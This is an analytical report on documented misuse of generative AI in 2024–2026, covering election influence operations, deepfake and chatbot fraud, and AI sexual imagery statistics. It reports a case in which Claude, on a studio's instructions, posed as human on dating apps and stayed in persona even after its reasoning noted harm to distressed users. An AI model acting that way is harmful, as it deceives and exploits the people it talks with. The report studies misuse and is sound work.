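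The list includes only cases that reporters noticed, and a similar German Marshall Fund list that started a few months earlier has 133 entries. The cost argument also applies better to a single video than to an influence operation, because a few hundred dollars matters little to a campaign that wants one fake, but the cost does matter to an operation that wants thousands of posts a month. The two authors had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were checking their own forecast.

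Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, monitored the campaigns as they happened. TechInformed reported that by May 2024 they had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. That summer they found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. They concluded that these cases had not meaningfully affected the results, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The American campaign had "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes", according to a passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

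In written evidence to Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute gave two reasons why misleading AI content had little effect. False statements by politicians and social media influencers were much more common, and the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already.

Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during the year's major elections. AI's share of political falsehoods was presumably higher, because the total appears to include falsehoods on every topic. Fact-checkers also choose what to examine and may not recognise a fake as AI. Still, the figure would have to be a large underestimate for the predicted flood of AI fakes to have happened on Facebook and Instagram.

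Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also reported that the company's image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading American politicians in the month before the vote. Many of the requests were probably jokes. Nobody knows how many of the people whose requests were rejected then used another generator.

### How much a small effect could hide

The strongest candidate for a deepfake that changed an election result comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake, but Slovakia restricts campaign coverage just before an election, which made the recording harder to rebut. Some late polls had put Šimečka's party ahead, and it lost by about five points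 to Smer, former prime minister Robert Fico's party. However, Smer had led most polls that year and might have won anyway.

Four months later, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans magician to make the recording, which took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant was fined $6 million and charged with 13 felonies, though a jury acquitted him in 2025. PolitiFact noted that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a human impersonator could have made the same recording, and that it could work only on people who believed the president was phoning them in person.

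Neither case shows whether votes changed. The usual finding is that there is no evidence AI altered a result, but this is a narrow claim because a fake that moves 1% of voters leaves the winner unchanged in most elections.

An effect of that size would also be almost impossible to detect. If pollsters compared 1,000 people who saw a fake with 1,000 who did not, and about half of each group supported the candidate it attacked, chance alone could easily produce a four-point gap between the groups. Reducing that gap to one point would take about 19,000 people in each group. The comparison would still be misleading, because people who see an attack on a candidate are more likely to dislike that candidate already.

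Fakes can also do harm without changing votes. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who studies deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they seemed quite effective at stirring partisan animosity. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in the same article that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about the "liar's dividend", the benefit politicians get when they dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. Counting fakes misses these cases because the recordings are real.

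### What influence operations used AI for

On 30 May 2024, OpenAI announced for the first time that it had removed influence operations from its services (Michigan Public, *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, 2024). Two of the five operations were from Russia, one was from China, one was from Iran, and one was run by STOIC, an Israeli company. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* reports that all five used AI, alongside other methods, to make content or to work faster, and that few people engaged with the results.

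Later threat reports describe much the same pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) concluded that people misusing its models were mostly fitting AI into their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. Some used several models, and one operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes one such workflow. A user, probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to write commentary on African politics to instructions from a manager, who sent back edits and detailed feedback. People chose the topics and got many of the articles published on news sites in several African countries under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD holder from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators found no credible evidence that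 Godsin exists, and the photograph used for him also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, mainly used ChatGPT to polish status reports. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and covered the harassment of dissidents at home and abroad. In October 2025 the user asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also mentioned experiments with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen.

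The finding about existing workflows covers only operations that OpenAI caught, but outside researchers found a similar change in one operation by studying what it published. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as a Washington news outlet. The site helped spread the false story that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from real news outlets.

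Wack and colleagues compared the site's articles before and after the change. The site's daily output more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans found the later articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study has no comparison site, so other changes made at the same time could explain some of the increase. But a reduction in labour fits the evidence well, since the operators got more articles of about the same quality. The study does not show that more people read them.

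### How companies measure reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in 2020. Content is in category 1 if it stays within one community on one platform, category 3 if it spreads through several communities on several platforms, and category 4 if mainstream media carry it. The top two categories are for content that celebrities amplify and content that is followed by a policy response or a call for violence. The table shows seven operations from OpenAI's February report and from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September.

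| Operation | What AI produced | Where it appeared | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian content in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | FM radio, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 | Anthropic |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments | Fake news pages, some regional news sites | 4 (low end) | OpenAI |
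| The invented scholar Manuel Godsin | Commentary articles | African news sites | 4 (low end) | OpenAI |
| Rybar, a Russian Telegram network | Posts and batches of comments | X and Telegram accounts, some with large followings | 3 (top end) | OpenAI |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Headlines, stories, image prompts | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 | Anthropic |
| About 70 invented news sites run from France | At least 8,913 articles | The network's own sites and X accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
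| Praise for a Kenyan minister | Tweets in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 | Anthropic |

All three operations in category 4 got their content into outlets that already had an audience. The French network had nearly 9,000 articles in about 20 languages but ranked near the bottom, so the volume of text made little difference. Anthropic found that influence operations reached the most real people when state media broadcast their content on radio or television.

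The scale measures how far content spread, not how many people saw it or whether it changed anyone's mind. A few regional sites ran the Argentine operation's articles, so it rates above Rybar, even though its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions and Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

OpenAI's best evidence on reach comes from something close to a natural experiment. A Rybar user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The tweets differed in wording, so the test is imperfect, but follower counts explain the gap much better than the text does.

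The Chinese police user's own figures also suggest low engagement. One unit claimed that of its more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. Videos attacking Takaichi on one of the campaign's apparent YouTube channels had at most four views each.

Clumsy operations are easier to catch than careful ones, so the average operation may be more successful than the average one described in a threat report. Anthropic also often bans users while they are preparing material, before they post it, which leaves their operations little time to find an audience.

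### Influence operations in 2026

In the nine influence cases in Anthropic's report, operators used AI for more of the organising than they had in 2024. The Russian-speaking user behind the radio content in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user also had it score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Officials in Iranian propaganda bodies used Claude for campaign plans and manuals that would otherwise have needed a staffed office.

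Some of the nine were businesses. Anthropic traced the 70 news sites to a French advertising agency whose articles took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. An Istanbul technology company sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. The platform ran about 1,000 fake accounts and drew on voter records for all 222 constituencies. Clients of such firms don't need technical skills or any visible connection to the campaign.

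The finding that operations used AI to speed up existing work still describes many of these cases. Staff at Russian state media used Claude much as an editor might use a junior colleague, and published through the same channels as before. The Bangladeshi operation fits less well, because it had no existing newsroom and AI did most of the work of one. One man with 29 Claude accounts used his own program to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, with little supervision, and queued some of the videos months ahead.

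OpenAI's reports from 2026 mostly show the older pattern. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described an operation, probably Chinese, that tried to stir up opposition to American data centres but showed no sign of reaching people beyond its own accounts. In August the company exposed accounts in Russia promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. AI wrote the promotional posts, but OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the institute's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. In October OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) reports that some legitimate outlets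 published them.

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national American vote since 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Better tracking may explain some of this increase, but hardly a factor of more than 2,700. Most political advertisers operate openly, so these figures don't measure influence operations. Many of the advertisements are probably misuse only if their makers meant viewers to believe they were real. An image of a Republican candidate cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton could be a crude joke or a deception, depending on who sees it.

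Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reported that two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees blamed Russia for a campaign to discredit candidates that used deepfake celebrities to urge people not to vote for Democrats. On 20 October, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

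The morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it, as did the AI summaries above Google's search results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* argues that this means AI can distribute false claims as well as produce them. When a false claim is new, a chatbot that searches the web may find nothing reliable to contradict it. Search engines have had the same weakness for years. The group may not have been targeting the chatbots.

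Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). But in a survey by political consultants, reported by Xinhua, about two in five voters said they had received election details through an AI search summary. People see those summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot.

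It is as hard to establish whether any of this affected votes as it was in 2024. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened, so a lack of reported influence operations might mean that fewer people were looking for them. Open Measures' *After the Vote* found heightened tension in online political communities after the election but no disruptive activity.

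### Why experiments find more persuasion

AI has changed people's opinions much more in controlled experiments than the record of real operations would suggest. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for video advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about ten points.

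*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations persuaded people more than a written message did. Models that made many factual claims were the most persuasive, though the more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a percentage point to the persuasive effect, which counts against a common fear from 2024 that AI would win votes by matching each message to a voter's personality.

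These experiments measure how a conversation affects people the researchers paid to take part, whereas influence operations have to find an audience first. If a message persuaded 4% of its readers, it would win over 6,000 people out of 150,000 readers, but only two out of 57. AI makes messages cheaper to produce and perhaps better, but the Rybar tweets differed in reach by a factor of more than 2,600, far more than wording could plausibly change the share of readers persuaded.

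Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* that, with the cost of getting people's attention included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and about $100 by ordinary campaign methods. They also found that ordinary methods are currently much easier to scale up, since a campaign can buy more advertisements but cannot easily find millions of people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot.

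The experiments probably overstate lasting effects as well. They measure opinions right after the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 40% of the change remained a month later. Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side. But participants in Lin's experiments knew they were talking to an AI, which an influence operation would hide.

In one of Anthropic's cases, an influence operation used AI to hold conversations instead of posting. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had an AI agent take over a real activist's identity on Telegram. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy the style, then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that AI was involved. The operation got round the shortage of willing listeners by using the identity of someone the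 contacts already trusted. Anthropic does not know whether it changed anyone's mind.

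## 2024–2026: fraud with cloned voices, faces and chatbots

Before 2022, thefts with a cloned voice were so rare that most accounts cite the same two. In 2019, thieves took $243,000 from a British energy firm. In the other case, which became public in October 2021, thieves reportedly cloned a company director's voice and obtained about $35 million in transfers. Many accounts say the person who took the call was in Hong Kong, but *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise*, a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, places the case in the United Arab Emirates, probably because the Emirati authorities investigated it.

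In both cases the thieves prepared an imitation of one person to use in calls to an employee who could transfer a large sum. The preparation was worth the effort for a company's bank account, but not for a pensioner's savings.

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues. According to *Global fraud surges*, an article from the accountants' professional body ACCA, all the other participants were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million, before anyone noticed the fraud.

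The case changed expectations because a video call had been a good way to check a suspicious message. The employee reportedly doubted the first message, which asked for a secret transaction, until familiar faces appeared on the call. Hong Kong police said the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings. The footage only had to show the supposed executives giving orders in one meeting, so the criminals did not have to hold a free conversation.

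The Philadelphia paper argues that banks should use AI to identify risky payments early and deliberately slow them down. In the Arup case, delaying the first few of the 15 transfers would have given someone time to telephone the real executives.

### Which parts of a scam became cheaper

Most scams that use AI are old types, such as fake romances, fake investments and urgent requests that seem to come from the boss. They need a believable message, a conversation, someone to impersonate and often a website. Ciara Weldon, an underwriter at the insurer Hiscox, told The Irish Times (2026) that cyber fraud used to require skill, research and good language, but that a fairly unsophisticated criminal can now commit it without them. Hiscox sells insurance against such losses, but police and AI developers describe the same change.

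Translation is the simplest example. In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation, probably run from Cambodia, that offered people money for trivial online tasks such as liking posts, and later asked them to pay to earn more. The operators used ChatGPT to write recruitment messages in languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Few criminal groups would have hired a Kinyarwanda translator for this, so cheap translation let the group reach victims it could not otherwise have reached.

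Scammers used to need far more labour to hold conversations with victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes cryptocurrency investment scams in which organised groups in Southeast Asia make trafficked people talk to victims over long periods. Scammers can now use AI to produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its victim. Some criminals sell this as a service. In 2025 Anthropic found a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers.

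Cheaper impersonation has made it worthwhile for scammers to copy private individuals. In a "distress" scam, a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. The FBI reports that people who complained of AI versions lost over $5 million in 2025. It also describes job applicants who use fake voices in online interviews. Their usual aim is access to the employer's network, which causes little direct loss, so figures for money stolen barely reflect these cases.

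Fake websites have also become cheaper to make, as the fake Joann shops showed. Maras (2026) notes in *AI crime*, a paper for a United Nations crime research institute, that people have manipulated commercial chatbots into building sites designed to steal personal information.

AI helps less at the end of a scam, when criminals need bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to receive and move the money. But Interpol warns that AI agents can plan and carry out a fraud campaign from start to finish, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Global Financial Fraud Reaches $442B, Driven by Autonomous AI Scams*. The warning doesn't establish how many criminals use agents this way.

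People also use chatbots to protect themselves, and OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that they used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. This estimate counts uses rather than victims, so it doesn't reflect that a scammer can produce messages for thousands of people in one session, while checking a text message protects one person.

### Fraud in the case records

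*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) examines 167 documented cases of fraud with AI or deepfakes from around the world between 2019 and 2025. It draws on routine activity theory, which holds that crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target that nobody capable is guarding. The number of cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became publicly available. Over time, companies made up a smaller share of the victims and individuals a larger one. Companies bore most of the losses at first, but the losses increasingly fell on individuals.

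This shift toward individual victims fits the fall in the time needed to make an imitation. When it took days, only companies were profitable targets, but once it took minutes, almost anyone could be. Part of the shift may come from reporting, however, because companies that lose money to a fake executive have a reason to keep quiet to protect their reputations, while newspapers can easily find individual victims willing to warn others.

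The study also finds wide differences between countries and cites China as evidence that targeted regulation can reduce exposure to AI fraud. A count of documented cases only weakly supports this claim, because a country will look safer if fewer of its cases become public.

In 2025 alone, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 134 times the 167 cases the study found worldwide in seven years. Those cases can show what kinds of AI fraud exist and roughly when each appeared, but not how common they are.

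The AI Incident Database has the same limits, and fraud has become its largest category. In the roundup covering November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". At least five of the 108 new entries involved fake versions of Elon Musk. Typically, an advertisement on a social network shows a politician, presenter or business leader endorsing an investment, and the criminals lead people who respond through a series of steps that ends in a money transfer. They can make many versions of an advertisement cheaply and keep the ones that attract clicks. In one Swedish case, such advertisements reportedly took SEK 500 million from 5,000 investors, an average of SEK 100,000 (roughly $10,000) each.

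In the next roundup, Atherton classed 22 of 109 new entries as scams that used synthetic media, more than any other type of harm. The criminals often adapted one template to feature local people whom viewers trusted. Reportedly, a video in Albania used an emergency physician and a journalist to sell a "miracle" cream, and one in Kosovo used a cardiologist and a journalist to sell a product for high blood pressure. Besides losing money, victims may harm their health if they follow the fake doctor's advice instead of getting real treatment.

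Fraud ranks first partly because Atherton searched the Southeastern European press. Nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without them, 13 scams would remain, fewer than the 16 entries on political manipulation, although the search also added at least one of those 16. Fraud is among the most common kinds of recorded misuse, but its exact rank is not reliable.

The records also over-represent fraud that people can see. Reporters can describe a fake video of a celebrity, but a victim who exchanged messages with a chatbot may never learn that it was one. Compare the Cloud's *81% of AI Fraud Cases in 2025 Relied on Deepfakes* reports an analysis of the same database by the news site Cybernews. The 81% is therefore probably much too high as an estimate for all AI fraud.

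### The dating apps of April 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes one of these less visible frauds. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas.

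Users saw a feed of profiles, as on any dating app. About three-quarters were AI personas and the rest were real people, and users couldn't tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users could buy more with coins sold in the app. The studio made money by keeping people talking, so it didn't need to persuade anyone to make one large transfer.

The studio had instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed sequence of stages in the conversation. Other software invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

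Claude sent each user an average of at most about 94 messages over the two weeks, or nearly seven a day. To match that volume, the studio would have needed about 350 people, each sending one message a minute for eight hours every day.

The studio did hire people, but mainly to pass the checks that a wary user might make. Someone who had a live video call with a real person would conclude that the app was genuine and be less suspicious of the other profiles. These workers joined by invitation, and the studio paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. When they chatted, a smaller AI model suggested three replies and they tapped one.

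The studio thus used AI for the work that grew with every extra user, and people for live video and for social media accounts that could follow a user back. The criminals in the Arup case faked a whole meeting with prepared footage, but such footage could not have answered the unplanned questions of thousands of dating-app users. Tools for altering a face or voice during a live call did exist, but the FBI notes that fake job applicants' lips do not always match their words, and that a cough may come without the matching movement. Such a flaw would do the most damage when a user had asked for the call because of doubts.

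Cost may have mattered as much as quality. The studio paid per call, and only some users asked for one, so real people may have been cheaper than software that could do the job reliably. The case is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the share of such work that still goes to people is worth watching, because it should fall as software for live video becomes cheap and convincing. If it fell, a video call would also no longer prove much about the person at the other end.

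The safeguards did little to stop the personas, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed the payments or the false advertising. In a few cases Claude's written reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but its reply continued in persona.

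The studio also used models from several AI companies. Claude handled the conversations, and models from other providers suggested replies to the human workers, scored faces for attractiveness and edited the profile pictures. Each company could see only part of the operation. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the other AI companies what it had found, and passed details of the apps to Apple and Google.

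Anthropic does not say how much users spent. Many presumably paid small sums and never learned they had been talking to software, so they had little reason to complain. The apps reached more people in two weeks than the number of AI-related complaints the FBI received in all of 2025.

### What the official loss figures count

The FBI is the best official source of separate figures for AI-related losses. Its complaint centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It marked 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. People aged 60 or over made 14% of the AI-related complaints but accounted for 39% of the money lost in them.

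A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This definition can include scams that used no AI. Criminals sell imaginary AI trading systems, and one fake cryptocurrency platform in Atherton's list was called Quantum AI. A complaint that named it would count as AI-related even if the scam used no AI. The definition also misses victims who did not suspect AI, and the FBI concedes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how much AI may be involved.

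The table shows the FBI's 2025 figures for seven kinds of fraud. Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending a payment, often by posing as an executive or supplier.

| Type | Reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% | 0.5% |
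| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% | 0.4% |

These shares are approximate, because the FBI's breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses.

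The shares in the last column depend heavily on what victims notice. Polished phishing messages are among the easiest things to make with a chatbot, yet only about one phishing complaint in 240 mentioned AI. A well-written email doesn't reveal whether a chatbot wrote it. Investment scams have a high share partly because their advertisements use famous faces that victims may later learn were fake, and partly because the product itself may be called AI.

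Other estimates are much higher but don't measure AI use any better. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. Both this figure and the group's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's. The group seems to have assumed that victims of AI scams report their losses as often as other victims do, and that those who report can tell AI was involved.

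Egyptian Streets cites a 2024 projection by the consultancy Deloitte that fraud driven by generative AI in the United States would grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023. At a steady growth rate, the projection implies about $22 billion for 2025, 25 times the FBI's AI-related losses and more than its total for all internet crime. Deloitte may have included fraud that nobody reports to the FBI, but its figure and the FBI's clearly measure different things.

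Interpol estimates that financial fraud in general caused $442 billion in losses worldwide, though the headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attributes the total to autonomous AI scams. The article also reports that fraud alerts circulated through Interpol have risen 54% since 2024. Police issue those alerts, mostly in European countries, so the rise reflects police activity as well as crime.

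### Whether AI has increased fraud

The losses Americans report to the FBI have risen every year since 2020, but they grew fastest before criminals had ChatGPT. Reported losses rose 64% in 2021, from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion, and 49% in 2022, to $10.3 billion. In the next three years they rose by 21%, 33% and 26%. If AI had set off a new wave of fraud, we might expect percentage growth to have sped up after 2022, and it did not. But percentage growth is harder to sustain from a larger base, and losses still rose by over $10 billion in those three years. Nobody can tell whether they would have levelled off without AI.

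Without any of the AI-related losses, the 2025 total would still be about $20 billion, 20% more than in 2024. So the losses in complaints that mention AI cannot account for most of the increase. AI could still have caused the whole increase if victims recognised it in only about a fifth of the losses it caused, which is possible given how few phishing complaints mention AI.

British figures count against a general surge in fraud. *Fraud trends in 2025* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that cases of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to send money, fell by 20% to their lowest level since 2021. The summary was published in September 2025, so its figures cannot cover the whole year. Easier impersonation should help this type of fraud more than most, though better checks by banks could have outweighed that help. The summary also reports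 a 76% rise in account takeovers, in which the criminal gets into the account and doesn't need the owner to send money.

Fraud against identity checks shows a change in method more clearly. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2025), the identity-checking company Sumsub reported that the overall fraud rate fell from 2.6% to 2.2% in 2025 while attacks with several coordinated stages rose by 180%. Sumsub, which sells protection against sophisticated fraud, concluded that only crude attempts were disappearing. Its rate includes only the attempts it caught, so the rate could also have fallen because better fakes went undetected.

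There is strong evidence that AI has changed how criminals commit fraud and whom they can profitably target. The evidence that it has increased total fraud is much weaker, because official figures do not show what would have happened without AI. The FBI did not track AI-related complaints before 2025, so its 2026 report could provide the first year-on-year comparison. But by then more victims will have heard of cloned voices, and some will mention AI where earlier victims would not have.

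## 2025–2026: sexual imagery moves to video and to a mainstream chatbot

Fake sexual imagery, the oldest widespread misuse of generative AI, changed in two ways in 2025. Video generators became good enough to make realistic clips of real people. At the end of the year, Grok, the chatbot built into X, began altering photographs of real people on request and posting the results publicly.

### Video generators and the pattern of 2022

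In December 2025 Kamachee and colleagues argued that misuse of video generators was following the same pattern as misuse of image generators in 2022. Systems such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo could by then produce coherent clips of nearly broadcast quality. OpenAI and Google ran these models on their own computers, but other developers had released open-weight video models, and hobbyists were adapting them for pornography as they had once adapted Stable Diffusion. The researchers expected that most of the abuse would again be made with a few poorly safeguarded models, and argued that developers who released such models could foresee it.

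To find out which models people used, they listed the general-purpose open-weight video models that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month to 8 October 2025 on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The list contained ten families of models. They then examined more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups. Most offered no way to count anything, so they settled on six Reddit forums (three of them explicit), Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models adapted to explicit content, and an archive of Civitai's models. They searched each of these for every model by name and recorded the number of results.

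The table gives each model's share of the explicit results, followed by its share of the other results.

| Model | Mentions on Reddit | Adapted models on Civitai and its archive | Clips on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% vs 16% | 62% vs 41% | 94% vs 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% vs 24% | 8% vs 9% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% vs 9% | 16% vs 24% | 5% vs 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% vs 11% | 6% vs 3% | 1% vs 6% |
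| The other six together | 8% vs 41% | 9% vs 24% | under 0.1% for both |

Four models account for about nine in ten explicit results both on Reddit and among the adapted models, and Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, accounts for 94% of the explicit clips. But Wan also accounts for 91% of the other clips, so much of its lead there reflects its general popularity. The paper names all four models as disproportionately explicit, but only Wan has a larger share of explicit results than of other results on every measure. For HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, the explicit share is the smaller one on two of the three measures.

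The counts are also crude. A search result on Reddit may be a complaint or a technical question, and older models have had more time to be mentioned. On Civitai, the researchers searched for only three explicit words, so they missed explicit clips described in other terms.

These figures cover all explicit content, including depictions of invented characters and consenting adults, so they don't measure abuse directly. The researchers counted explicit content because searching for non-consensual intimate imagery would have been ethically and legally risky, and its makers tend to hide it. They assumed that a model popular for explicit content in general is also popular for abuse. This would be wrong for a model used mainly for cartoon pornography, but they saw no sign that any of the ten was. The assumption seems reasonable for ranking the models, since both uses require much the same abilities,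 but it can't be used to estimate how much abuse there is.

The best evidence that developers' choices matter comes from still images. Stability AI filtered adult material out of the training data for the second version of Stable Diffusion. Researchers found 186 explicit adaptations of that version on Civitai, compared with 37,075 of the first. But users could keep using the first version, so the gap partly reflects which model they preferred, as does the gap between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

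Filtering also appears to have failed in at least one video model. Alibaba's technical report on Wan has one sentence about removing inappropriate material from the training data, and the model still became popular for making explicit content. The researchers asked all ten developers for details and received one brief reply.

### A rise of 26,362%

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, counts abuse directly, because its analysts find and assess sexual images of children. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that they found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

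The percentage is so large because analysts found only 13 videos in 2024. If they had found 26, the 3,440 found in 2025 would have been a rise of about 13,100%. The IWF later counted three more videos for 2025, so its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives the rise as 26,385%.

Other measures for the same year rose far less. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a combined 8,029 AI images and videos, up 14%. Reports containing such material rose 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

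The 14% figure implies that realistic AI still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to the 4,586 listed in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Offenders may have moved from pictures to video, or analysts may have come across different sites. One page can hold many files, so a few large finds can change a yearly total. The 4,586 images made up 1% of all child abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025.

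Growth within 2025 gives a better idea of the pace. The Japan Times reported that the IWF found 1,286 AI videos in the first half of the year, against two in the same months of 2024. That leaves about 2,150 of the year's total for the second half, roughly two-thirds more than in the first. The jump from 2024 probably happened because the tools had become good enough. The IWF saw the first realistic AI videos on the dark web in 2024, so they appeared about a year at most before the jump.

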